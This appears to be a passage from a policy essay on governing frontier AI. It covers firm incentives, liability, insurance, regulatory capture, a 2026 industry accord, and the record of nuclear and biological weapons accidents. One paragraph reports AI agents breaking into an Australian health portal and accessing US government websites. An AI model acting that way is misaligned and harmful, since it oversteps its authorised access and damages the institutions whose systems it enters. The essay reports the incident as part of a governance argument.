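The strongest case for trusting firms to act without a law is that customers, staff and investors reward care. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He reports that after a few such messages, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He adds that Anthropic has several times given up revenue or much of its lead to act on its mission. If he is right, safety work slows a firm but also attracts talent and customers, contrary to the race model's assumption.

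The blogger thezvi argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that a leading company leads others to copy its safety practices, but also to hurry to match its models. He thinks that even Anthropic's practices fall far short of what is needed. In February, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause if its safeguards were inadequate.

Reputation gives a firm the most reason to prevent harm when customers can see a fault and trace it to the firm. A chatbot that gives bad medical advice may lose users within a week, but people outside a firm may not notice that its model weights are poorly protected until someone steals them. A firm's good name is also one of its assets and already counts toward the most it can lose, so reputation does not raise that limit. It can still make small accidents and near misses expensive, which gives a firm a reason to fix weaknesses before they cause something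 worse.

### Liability after Bhopal

In December 1984, toxic gas escaped from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. The American firm Union Carbide held just over half the shares in the Indian company that owned the plant. India's government claimed $3.3 billion from Union Carbide. An American court sent the case to India, and in 1989 Union Carbide settled for $470 million, or less than $1,000 for each of the more than 500,000 people registered as injured. An Indian court convicted seven former managers and staff of the Indian company in 2010, and in 2023 India's Supreme Court refused to reopen the settlement.

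Union Carbide paid without going bankrupt, so its assets did not limit what it paid. The victims had to pursue a parent company in another country through a separate subsidiary, while the company blamed sabotage. A firm can therefore expect to pay far less than its assets are worth. Victims of an AI catastrophe could face similar obstacles and also have to prove which model caused the harm and whether the developer or a user was at fault.

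A firm's incentive to prevent harm also depends on the liability rule. Under strict liability a firm pays for any harm it causes, and under a negligence rule it pays only if it took less than due care. Shavell showed that negligence gives a poorly funded firm a stronger incentive, because a firm that takes due care escapes liability. But in the invented case, even a negligence rule would not persuade the firm to take due care. Due care costs $6.1 billion, while spending $2.8 billion and accepting the risk of bankruptcy costs the firm about $4.2 billion on average. The firm would choose due care only if it had at least $3.7 trillion to lose. Courts would also have to decide what due care means for a technology whose developers are still discovering how it fails.

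### Insurance

Firms with too few assets to pay for the harm they might cause have little reason to buy insurance. If Shavell's person with $30,000 bought $100,000 of cover, 70% of the premium would pay for losses he would never have borne. If the law makes insurance compulsory, the firm pays for the whole expected harm through its premium. In the invented case, fair cover would cost $14.4 billion at the level of care the firm would otherwise choose and $1.4 billion at the level best for society. The firm would save money by spending an extra $3.3 billion on care to cut its premium by $13 billion.

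Compulsory liability insurance works only if the insurer can see how careful the firm is. Otherwise, as Shavell (2005) found in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, it weakens the firm's incentive to take care, because the firm has passed on the loss and pays the same premium whatever it does. An insurer could check whether a developer keeps its weights on isolated servers, but would find it harder to check whether managers listen to an engineer who wants to delay a release. Amodei's plan to give outside evaluators the same access as employees could help. The insurer would also need $10 trillion to pay the claim, and one with less would be judgment-proof itself.

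Insurance and liability could still give firms a reason to prevent harms of up to hundreds of billions of dollars. For larger harms, Shavell discusses direct safety rules and criminal penalties, which do not depend on a firm's ability to pay. These rules and penalties need a public authority that understands what the firm is doing.

### Policing by rivals

Firms have a reason to police each other when one firm's accident would hurt them all. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. American nuclear utilities saw that another accident anywhere could end public tolerance of every plant, and within the year they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. It sends teams that include staff from other plants to inspect each site, and it shares its ratings with member companies' chief executives. The industry's mutual insurer also takes the ratings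 into account. Peer inspectors know the work well, and an executive whose plant does badly has to face other executives whose companies would suffer if it had an accident.

Amodei wants each AI company to act as if the Hugging Face attack had happened to it. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed a standards body to test frontier models across the industry, and other AI leaders have endorsed it, as Siegler (2026) noted in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*. Such a body could spread good practice quickly and would have access to expertise that most governments lack.

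Most of the nuclear utilities were regional monopolies with regulated prices, so they could help one another without losing customers. But AI developers compete for the same users, and one might gain from a rival's accident if governments punished only the rival. Amodei also notes that some agreements to limit the pace of development are legally difficult and would need government support.

Even the nuclear institute needed a public regulator behind it. For years it pressed the owner of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to improve, with little effect. In 1987 the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute then sent the board a severe criticism of the company's management, and the top executives left. An AI standards body could similarly inspect and criticise a stubborn member, but only a government, or a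 body authorised by one, could close a laboratory.

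## Why might governments fail to serve the public as AI stewards?

The officials who could close a dangerous laboratory have interests of their own, and so do the voters they answer to. The main public choice arguments, which date from the 1950s to the early 1970s, explain how those interests can lead a government to pass rules that harm the public even if no official takes a bribe.

### Concentrated gains and scattered losses

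Suppose a government requires every AI model to pass a test so expensive that only five firms can afford it. Safe from new competitors, the five raise their prices. Each firm gains $10 billion, and each of 330 million people loses $200. The rule can pass even though the firms gain $50 billion and the public loses $66 billion, which leaves the country $16 billion worse off.

In *The Logic of Collective Action*, Mancur Olson (1965) explained why a small group can outspend a much larger one. Suppose a rule would gain each of five firms $10 billion and cost each of 330 million citizens $200. A firm that spends $100 million on lobbying and raises the rule's chance of passing by two percentage points can expect to gain $200 million, so it has reason to lobby even if the other four do nothing. A citizen who gives $20 to a campaign against the rule would have to cut its chance of passing by ten points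 to get her money's worth. If other people defeat the rule, she saves $200 without giving anything. When most citizens reason like this, they may together raise less money than the five firms.

Many of them will never hear of the rule. Anthony Downs argued in *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957) that voters have little reason to study policy because one vote almost never decides an election, an idea now known as rational ignorance. If a vote had a one-in-a-million chance of defeating the rule, it would be worth a fiftieth of a cent to a voter who thought only of her own $200, but $16,000 to one who cared about the country's $16 billion. Rational ignorance is less of a problem among public-spirited voters, though they still have to work out what a testing rule does.

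Scattered interests sometimes win, as when the US Clean Air Act of 1970 imposed heavy costs on carmakers to benefit the general public. James Q. Wilson, in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), credited such laws to political entrepreneurs who use a scandal or disaster to rouse the public. They may now have that chance with AI. In an exit poll reported in NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026), two-thirds of American voters said AI would do society more harm than good. But few of those voters will follow the drafting of a technical standard, where firms could regain much of what they lost under a popular law.

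The result changes if the test also makes disaster less likely. If the test lowered the chance of the $10 trillion catastrophe in the earlier example by 0.2 percentage points, it would save $20 billion on average, and the country would have a net gain of $4 billion.

### Regulation that an industry wants

George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries usually obtain regulation for themselves and shape it to their own benefit. The state can keep out competitors by force of law, which no cartel can do. Stigler pointed out that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines, had not allowed any new major carriers since its creation in 1938. Requiring a licence to train frontier models could protect today's developers in the same way.

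Later events fit the theory less well. In 1978 Congress deregulated the airlines, ending 40 years of protection, although most of them opposed it. It later abolished the Civil Aeronautics Board.

### Agencies that seek larger budgets

In *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971), William Niskanen assumed that officials want the largest budget they can get, because their pay, staff and standing grow with it. An agency knows what its work costs, while the legislature has only a rough idea. The agency can therefore offer a single large package, which the legislature will accept as long as the package as a whole is worth its price.

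Suppose an agency tests AI models at $10 million a test. The first test is worth about $15 million to the public, and each further test is worth $0.1 million less than the one before. The public gains most from 50 tests, which cost $500 million and are worth about $625 million. But the agency can ask for 100 tests, which cost $1 billion and are worth $1 billion. The public then pays for twice as many tests as it needs and loses the $125 million gain.

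Patrick Dunleavy objected to Niskanen's argument that officials seek larger budgets, on the grounds that senior officials often prefer interesting policy work to running a large department. Governments are also short of technical staff, so too much testing is hardly the problem at present. Niskanen's argument is stronger against an agency that builds frontier AI itself, because legislators would find it hard to judge its requests for more computing power.

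### Captured regulators and state owners

Capture requires a private firm that gains from it, so nationalising AI could reduce this danger by removing the private owners. But it would also give officials direct control of the AI, which would make them more likely to use it for themselves, for example to watch their opponents.

State ownership would also leave the government to inspect its own work. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety until 1974, when Congress gave the two jobs to separate agencies. Governments have also had serious accidents with weapons they owned. Limits on the jobs officials may take after leaving government can help prevent regulatory capture, but they don't stop a minister from misusing a state-owned system. For that, the public needs courts and legislatures that can overrule the minister.

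### How AI firms can influence their regulators

For a 2024 paper, *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about regulatory capture in the United States. Most feared that capture would produce weak regulation or none. Fifteen described agenda-setting, in which firms influence which questions policymakers take up. Thirteen mentioned advocacy, ten mentioned the industry's influence on academic research, and nine mentioned its management of information. The impressions of 17 people cannot show how much capture there was, but they suggest which kinds of influence to investigate.

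Governments depend on AI firms for information, and a regulator that waits for companies to report will miss whatever they hide or overlook. Events in 2026 made this dependence easy to see. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, recounts that OpenAI learned in August that one of its agents had broken into the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health system, and told the Australian government on September 10, through a public mailbox. Transluce, an independent laboratory, discovered that other agents had accessed websites of the US Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which OpenAI had not noticed.

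Governments also need people who understand frontier AI, and most of those people work in the industry or close to it. Officials recruited from there bring knowledge, but they may share their former colleagues' assumptions or hope to rejoin them. Scott Kupor, now one of the four leaders of the US government's AI task force, was a managing partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Rishi Sunak, who founded Britain's AI Safety Institute as prime minister, took advisory posts at Microsoft and Anthropic in 2025, though he said he would give the pay to charity. Neither career is proof that a decision was biased. Long waiting periods between government and industry jobs would reduce suspicion of bias but make experts harder to hire.

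Lobbying can also be a form of technical help. In late September, Amodei gave the Senate majority leader, John Thune, suggestions for a draft bill on catastrophic risks, according to Görgen. A legislator with few specialists on staff may welcome such suggestions but be unable to tell what their author left out.

### AI money in the 2026 elections

Two groups with funding from the AI industry opposed each other in the US midterm elections. Public First, which Anthropic helped to fund, wanted stricter regulation and spent more than $63 million by its own count. Leading the Future wanted light federal rules and spent at least $54 million, NDTV Profit reported. Its backers included Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. A central dispute, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*, was whether a single national system should override state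 AI laws.

The most expensive fight was over Alex Bores, who had written New York's AI law and was running for Congress. Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing him, and Public First spent $15 million supporting him. He lost the Democratic primary in June.

In November, 41 of Leading the Future's 48 candidates won, compared with 10 of Public First's 17. These counts are weak evidence of influence, because many of Leading the Future's candidates held safe seats. By late October, only 5% of AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, according to an analysis by The Intercept that Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarises. Committees linked to Leading the Future often lost when they took risks. For example, they spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, and a Democrat took her seat.

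The spending could still have worked by frightening lawmakers. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'* reports that Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of the industry, claimed Leading the Future wanted to "intimidate" lawmakers out of regulating AI. If she is right, Bores's defeat may have influenced legislators who never faced ads themselves, and a count of wins would miss that effect. Bores thought the spending had drawn attention to the issue.

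Capture is harder here than in the invented case, where all five firms wanted the same rule, because the industry's money was divided. But both groups got most of their money from technology fortunes and favoured AI development, so no group with comparable funds represented voters who wanted much less of it.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

In October 2018 and March 2019, two nearly new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing 346 people. On both flights, a faulty reading from one sensor led software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the aircraft, but it had delegated much of the checking to Boeing's own employees.

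In 2020 a committee of the House of Representatives described how the FAA's reliance on Boeing employees to act on its behalf went wrong. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, long enough to lose the aircraft. Some of the employees acting for the FAA knew of the result, but none told the agency. Boeing later got the FAA's agreement to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. Boeing also had a financial reason to play down the changes, because it had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if the pilots needed simulator training. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents who acted for the FAA reported undue pressure.

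Better information would not have been enough. After the first 737 MAX crash, the FAA's own analysts estimated that the fault, if not fixed, could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency warned pilots but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. It grounded the aircraft only after the second crash, two days after China had done so.

Delegating safety checks to manufacturers' staff has a better record than this case suggests. American passenger airlines went almost 16 years without a major crash, from February 2009 to January 2025, while the FAA relied heavily on such staff. Congress kept the system in its 2020 reform, but gave the FAA more say over who does the checking and prohibited companies from interfering with the checkers.

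### The White House Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the text. Each company promises to monitor its models for dangerous capabilities and unintended hacking, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An external auditor or evaluator will assess the same controls, and an independent committee of the company's board will receive the reports.

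The accord is voluntary and has no penalties. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) brings together reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had the idea and circulated the draft. Nvidia's chief executive and administration officials reportedly helped with the wording. Microsoft and Amazon attended the signing lunch but did not sign.

Each company chooses its own auditor. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the government appoints no auditor and that there is no common method of testing, and Görgen adds that no public authority receives the results. Evidence from pollution audits suggests that such arrangements matter. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the firms that audited their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, tried assigning auditors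 at random, paying them from a central fund and rechecking some of their readings. The auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories polluted less.

Five days after the signing, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Its stated task is to coordinate federal work so that America keeps its lead in the technology, iDNES.cz (2026) reported. The charter it adopted on October 15 gave it until February 12, 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the force's leaders warned companies not to delay notifying the government of incidents, and that the force will build a system for reporting them. At its first meeting, the force discussed no new laws or rules. It commissioned a risk report from the president's science advisers, whose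 co-chair, David Sacks, had dismissed Amodei's plan as capture.

The Justice Department created its own task force to work with the new body. Its remit includes advising on laws that promote AI "without burdensome regulation". Prosecutors may have to notify it before opening an investigation or bringing charges in AI cases. The National Law Review (2026) expects this to slow prosecutors down and give companies' lawyers another place to make their case.

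On December 3 the six companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by December 31, and to have minimum internal standards in place by January 31, 2027. They "will aim" to have the board committees meet by that day too, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026) adds that the companies will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. Nine weeks after the signing, the accord had produced a timetable but no audit that outsiders could read.

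### Capture, deference or a first step?

People often allege capture without proving it. Sacks used the word for a binding rule, whereas most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed feared that capture would prevent binding rules. Under the stricter standard that Daniel Carpenter and David Moss set in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), someone who alleges capture should say what the public interest required, then show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest, and that the industry intentionally caused the shift.

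The accord meets part of that standard. An industry leader drafted the text, and the companies kept control of the audits. But it is hard to show that the industry changed the administration's policy. The administration already preferred cooperation to regulation, and the vice president praised that preference on the day of the signing (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). The Free Press Journal's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* reports that Amodei and Altman had both pushed for government guardrails, so two of the companies wanted more than the accord gave them. And in June the same administration had barred foreigners from Anthropic's best models, which a captured government would have been unlikely to do.

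Deference fits these facts better than capture does. The government let the companies write their own promises because it agreed that they should police themselves. The public may be no safer under deference, but a change of mind in the White House could end it, while a captured agency would resist reform.

Zuckerberg called the accord "a start", and its text leaves room for laws to follow. He could be right. The companies have publicly promised specific actions by specific dates, and a legislature could later make those actions compulsory. The accord will look more like a first step if the auditors publish findings that embarrass the companies, or if the Force makes incident reports mandatory.

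### The case against government control

Adam Thierer, an analyst at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, objects to government control of AI even by well-meaning officials. In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he treats full ownership, public shareholdings and profit-sharing "partnerships" as versions of one mistake. He argues that markets are a process of discovery in which firms try many ideas and customers reject most of them. If governments part-owned AI companies, officials would have to decide which firms to support and which technical approaches to develop. Thierer expects this to reduce competition and innovation, and he also sees dangers to free speech.

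A government regulator might well protect a favoured AI model from a better one, much as the US federal telephone regulator once protected AT&T's monopoly. In the 1950s it backed AT&T's ban on the Hush-A-Phone, a plastic cup that fitted over the mouthpiece so that others in the room could not overhear. A court overturned the decision in 1956.

Discovery by trial and error works when people survive the errors. Customers can stop using a poor chatbot, but they cannot undo the release of a model that helps someone make a biological weapon. Thierer's argument is also mainly about ownership and central planning. He accepts taxes and generally applicable regulation as more sensible ways to deal with concerns about AI, so someone could agree with him about nationalisation and still want a law on how developers guard their models' weights.

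### Regulators that resisted, and what capture implies

Some regulators have stood up to industry. In 1960 a company asked the US Food and Drug Administration to approve its American version of thalidomide. Frances Kelsey, the medical officer in charge, kept demanding better evidence of safety despite repeated pressure from the company. The drug harmed more than 10,000 babies worldwide but fewer than 20 in the United States, where the company had given out samples. Carpenter, in *Reputation and Power* (2010), argues that the agency's officials guarded a reputation for protecting the public, a motive missing from Niskanen's account of officials as budget-seekers. But the same agency approved the opioid OxyContin in 1995, and the official who had overseen the review was working for the drug's manufacturer about three years later.

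The risk that AI companies will capture a regulator is a weak reason to leave power with them, because without a regulator they could do what they want anyway. Stigler's followers can answer that a captured regulator may be worse than none, because it gives the firms' wishes the force of law. In the invented case, the country would have been $16 billion better off without the rule. Similarly, the FAA's certification of the 737 MAX may have given airlines and passengers more confidence in the plane than Boeing's word alone would have.

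Carpenter and Moss distinguish strong from weak capture. Under strong capture, the public would be better off with no regulation at all, as with a licensing scheme that only kept out rivals. Under weak capture, the industry has bent the rules but the public still benefits from them, so the sensible response is to repair the agency. For example, if lobbyists had softened a rule requiring AI developers to guard their models' weights, repealing it would still make the weights easier to steal.

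## How safely have states kept nuclear and biological weapons?

A government that took control of frontier AI would have to guard the models' weights, stop its own staff from misusing them and admit its mistakes. No state has yet done this long enough to have a track record. The closest comparison is with nuclear and biological weapons, which governments have built, stored and moved for more than 80 years.

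### Accidents with American hydrogen bombs

From the late 1950s until 1968, the US Air Force kept some B-52 bombers carrying hydrogen bombs in the air, so that a surprise Soviet attack could not destroy them all on the ground. On January 24, 1961, one of these bombers broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina. Three of the crew died, and two bombs fell, each about 250 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. One of the two operated much as it would have if the crew had dropped it on purpose.

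Eight years later Parker Jones, a safety supervisor at Sandia National Laboratories, concluded in a memo that three of the bomb's four safety mechanisms had given no protection and that a single switch had prevented a catastrophe. The public did not see the memo until 2013, when the Los Angeles Times reported on it in *H-bomb nearly detonated on East Coast in 1961, author writes*. According to the South China Morning Post, the US government had repeatedly denied that safety flaws in its nuclear weapons put Americans in danger.

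On January 17, 1966, another B-52 collided with a refuelling tanker above the Spanish village of Palomares, killing seven airmen. Two of the bomber's four nuclear bombs broke open on land and scattered plutonium. A third landed largely intact, and the US Navy needed 80 days to recover the fourth from the sea. Some of the land was still contaminated half a century later.

A third bomber caught fire and crashed near Thule in Greenland on January 21, 1968, killing one of the crew and spreading more plutonium. The Air Force had kept it circling an American radar base, as a back-up to sensors on the ground, so that the crew could report whether the Soviet Union had attacked the base. In his half of Sagan and Waltz's *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, the political scientist Scott Sagan points out that if one of the plane's own bombs had gone off in a crash, it would have looked like the attack the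 crew was there to confirm. The Pentagon stopped these flights only after Thule, seven years after Goldsboro (Arms Control Wonk, 2013).

Missiles on the ground had accidents too. On September 18, 1980, an airman working on a Titan II missile near Damascus, Arkansas, dropped a heavy socket, which fell down the silo and pierced a fuel tank. Early the next morning the missile exploded, killing one airman, injuring 21 other people and throwing the warhead out of the silo. The warhead did not detonate, and the Air Force would not publicly confirm that it was there. Two years earlier, a leak at another Titan II site, in Kansas, had killed two airmen.

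### The Soviet false alarm of 1983

On September 26, 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched one missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He thought the Americans would not start a war with only five missiles, he distrusted the new system, and ground radar showed nothing. Sunlight on high clouds had caused the false alarm.

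Less than four weeks earlier, Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner, and Soviet leaders were unusually afraid of an American attack. Another officer might have passed the warning on as real, though his superiors might still have doubted it. Petrov later said he was reprimanded for failing to fill in his log. The public learned of the alarm only in the 1990s.

### Six armed missiles at Minot

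On August 30, 2007, a B-52 flew from Minot in North Dakota to Barksdale in Louisiana with 12 cruise missiles under its wings. Nobody involved knew that six of them still had their nuclear warheads. Staff at Minot had changed the plan for which missiles to move, but the crews worked from papers that listed the old set, according to the Defense Science Board's *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008).

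Four groups should have checked the missiles before take-off, but none did so properly. The navigator inspected only the six unarmed missiles under the right wing, according to *Air Force Relieves Commanders Involved in Nuclear Weapons Incident*, from DVIDS, the US military's news service. *The Nuclear Wake-Up Call*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that the armed missiles sat unnoticed for another nine hours after landing. A crew at Barksdale then followed the correct procedure and found the warheads.

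The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, traced the causes to more than a decade earlier. Minot had once marked unarmed missiles with signs on several sides and orange cones, but by 2007 it used a single sheet of paper. The Air Force had stopped requiring crews to sign for bomber weapons each time they changed hands. Inspectors had not noticed that procedures were getting laxer, and some of their readiness tests involved only one aircraft. Official reports had warned since 1995 that nuclear work was losing attention and skilled people. A Task Force on Nuclear Weapons Management, appointed by the defence secretary in 2008, found a serious loss of expertise and discipline. It also noted that the Air Force had mistakenly sent missile parts to Taiwan in 2006.

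### Accidents and experiments that governments hid

Local people saw the wreckage at Goldsboro and Damascus, so those accidents were public, but governments hid other failures much longer. On September 29, 1957, a tank of radioactive waste exploded at Mayak, a plant near Kyshtym in the Urals that made plutonium for Soviet bombs. The tank's cooling system had failed. Over the next two years the authorities moved about 10,000 people away, many of them without an honest explanation, and they did not admit the accident until 1989. The exiled biologist Zhores Medvedev described it in 1976, but some Western nuclear officials dismissed his account. The CIA had reports of an accident in the area and had not published them, even though the United States had good reason to embarrass the Soviet Union.

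An anthrax outbreak that began in April 1979 killed at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, while American officials suspected Compound 19, a military laboratory in the city. US intelligence analysts had found signs of roadblocks and decontamination trucks around it, according to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents. The military did not tell even local health officials what had happened. Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again* suggests that the health officials might have saved more lives if they had known.

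The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson had at first favoured the meat explanation. After the Soviet Union collapsed, he took a team to Sverdlovsk to investigate. The KGB had seized hospital records, so the team interviewed victims' families at home, as Brickley recounts in *Matthew Meselson*. From the interviews and other records, they worked out where the victims had been in the days before they fell ill.

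Most of those places lay in a narrow strip running from the military laboratory to the southern edge of the city. Livestock had died further south along the same line, and the wind had blown in that direction shortly before the outbreak. Deaths from bad meat would not have lined up with the wind. Meselson and his colleagues concluded in *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994) that the laboratory had released the anthrax. Soviet and Russian officials had denied this for ten years, according to The Moscow Times' *Anthrax Probe Points to Military Lab*.

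The laboratory should not have been working on anthrax weapons. The Soviet Union had joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned them from 1975 but provided for no inspections, and it secretly expanded its programme. Much of the work went on in Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to make vaccines and other medical products. Tens of thousands of people worked in the programme, yet Western governments did not grasp its size until Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the breach in 1992. A government that is trying to keep its promises can still have an accident, but this breach was deliberate and lasted about 17 years.

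Between 1944 and 1974, American government agencies paid for experiments that exposed people to radiation, often without their knowledge or consent. Many of them were black, poor, imprisoned or gravely ill, according to an editorial in the Los Angeles Times (1995). In 1947 an official of the Atomic Energy Commission ordered that documents on human experiments stay secret if they might upset the public or lead to lawsuits, which protected the agency's reputation but had little to do with national security.

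A congressional report described some of the experiments in 1986, but there was no full inquiry until President Bill Clinton set one up in January 1994. He apologised in October 1995, when the inquiry reported. According to the American Institute of Physics' *Panel Releases Report on Human Radiation Experiments* (1995), the inquiry's members thought that the radiation had probably done less harm than the secrecy and the later failure to be honest.

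### Live anthrax from a US Army laboratory

In May 2015 a private company found live anthrax spores in a sample that should have contained only dead ones. The sample came from the US Army's Dugway Proving Ground in Utah, which supplied killed anthrax to laboratories working on ways to protect troops. The Pentagon first counted 86 laboratories that had received live spores, but the final count was 194. GAO, Congress's audit office, counted 575 shipments of live spores between 2004 and 2015. Nobody fell ill, because the samples contained very few live spores and trained staff handled them.

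Part of the problem was scientific, because a laboratory can prove that every spore in a batch is dead only by using up the whole batch. Dugway had tested each batch after irradiating it and found no live spores. The U.S. Army's *AR 15-6 Investigation Report* (2015) found no single cause, but it did find that Dugway's leaders had played down earlier mishaps or blamed outsiders, and that some staff had manipulated the records used to certify spores as dead. Inspectors came only every two or three years and gave notice, and laboratories tended to cut back dangerous work before a visit. The inspectors also did not review how the laboratories produced the samples. The deputy defence secretary called the shipments "a massive institutional failure", according to CIDRAP's *Poor inactivation, testing blamed for DoD anthrax errors*.

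### Normal accidents and high reliability

The sociologist Charles Perrow, who had studied the accident at Three Mile Island, argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some technologies will have serious accidents however hard people try to prevent them. These technologies are complex, so small faults combine in ways nobody foresees, and tightly coupled, so one step follows another too quickly for people to work out what is wrong and stop it. Back-up devices may not help, because they add complexity and make operators overconfident.

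Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, were more hopeful. From the mid-1980s they studied organisations that did dangerous work with few accidents, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control. They thought that an organisation could become highly reliable if its leaders put safety first, built in back-ups, trained staff constantly, learned from mistakes and let people on the spot act on their own judgement. On an American carrier, for instance, even the lowest-ranking sailor can call off a landing.

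Sagan tested both theories on American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) and mostly sided with Perrow. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the Air Force put nuclear warheads on nine of the ten test missiles at a base in California, then launched the tenth in a test scheduled before the crisis. Nobody in charge had considered that Soviet observers might mistake the launch for an attack. At a base in Montana, officers rigged their missiles so they could launch them without higher approval, and someone later altered the evidence to hide this. On October 28, air defence officers heard that a missile from Cuba was about to hit Tampa, Florida, because a radar operator had loaded a tape of a simulated attack. Sagan found that the military did not change the relevant procedures after any of these incidents.

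He argues that self-interest explains the failure to learn. Leaders escape blame if they can pin an accident on a junior operator, and replacing an operator costs less than changing a system. Operators know this, so they report as little as they can. Half a century later, Dugway's managers similarly played down mishaps in reports to headquarters.

Leveson, Dulac and colleagues argue in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009) that both theories have weaknesses. Perrow put nuclear weapons among the riskiest technologies, yet none has detonated by accident. He also conceded that he might have judged some systems to be complex partly because they had many accidents, which would make his argument circular. The Berkeley researchers chose to study organisations that had already succeeded. Air traffic control is safe partly because its designers kept aircraft far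 apart and gave controllers time to correct mistakes, so it was never tightly coupled. An aircraft carrier crew in peacetime can cancel a flight in bad weather with little consequence.

The accidents support Perrow and Sagan on the limits of back-ups. At Goldsboro the break-up of the aircraft disabled two safety mechanisms at once. At Thule the back-up could have created the false alarm it was meant to prevent. The failure at Minot, however, unfolded slowly and was easy to understand. Four groups skipped a simple check on missiles they believed to be harmless, after years in which their superiors had given less and less attention to nuclear work.

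The Minot incident therefore gives some support to the Berkeley view that training and leadership matter. The crews who looked after land-based missiles still signed for every warhead, and the Defense Science Board thought those units had stayed focused on their job. But in 2014 the Air Force found that nearly 100 missile launch officers in Montana had been involved in cheating on competence tests.

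Good organisation can make accidents rarer, but the American record gives little reason to think that such organisation lasts without constant pressure, or that an organisation will report its own lapses.

### The defence, and what survival can prove

States have built more than 100,000 nuclear warheads, and since 1945 none has detonated by accident or without authority. In all the weapons accidents described here, the last barrier held. The United States and the Soviet Union also made their arsenals safer. American engineers added locks that needed a code from higher command, and the Air Force ended its armed patrols and retired the Titan II. After Minot, the defence secretary forced out both the civilian and the military head of the Air Force, which is more accountability than most company directors face. GAO's *Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2018) reports that the Pentagon had made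 progress on the 35 recommendations that followed the anthrax shipments but still had work to do.

This is a real achievement, and anyone who predicted in 1950 that a bomb would soon go off by accident was wrong. But 81 years is a short time in which to measure a small risk. Suppose someone thinks that the yearly chance of an accidental or unauthorised detonation is either 1% or 0.1%, and at first considers the two equally likely. The chances of 81 years without one are then:

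0.99⁸¹ = 44%, if the yearly risk is 1%

0.999⁸¹ = 92%, if the yearly risk is 0.1%

The clean record is about twice as likely if the risk is the lower figure than if it is 1% a year, so it should raise her confidence in the lower figure from 50% to 68%. That leaves a 32% chance that the risk is 1% a year, and at that rate a detonation in the next 81 years would be more likely than not. The calculation assumes a constant risk, but safeguards have improved and arsenals have shrunk since the 1980s.

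The absence of a full nuclear war is even weaker evidence of safety. Such a war would have left few people to study the record, so those who study it will almost always find that no such war has happened, however likely it was. An accidental nuclear explosion in North Carolina would have left plenty of witnesses, so its absence is stronger evidence.

Near misses also provide evidence, but people can read them in opposite ways. Leveson and colleagues observe that Sagan's cases could show either how lucky the United States was or how well its defences worked. If ten near misses each had a 10% chance of ending in a detonation, there would still be a 35% chance of no detonation at all, and the safeguards would then look excellent.

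A barrier that engineers have designed and tested gives some reason to expect that it will also stop the next accident. At Damascus the warhead's safety design seems to have worked as intended. At Goldsboro a safety device worked, but Jones thought the bomb was not safe enough for the flights that carried it. In 1983 the Soviet Union depended on one officer's guess about American strategy, and a lucky guess gives very little reason to expect success next time.

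### How far the comparison holds for AI

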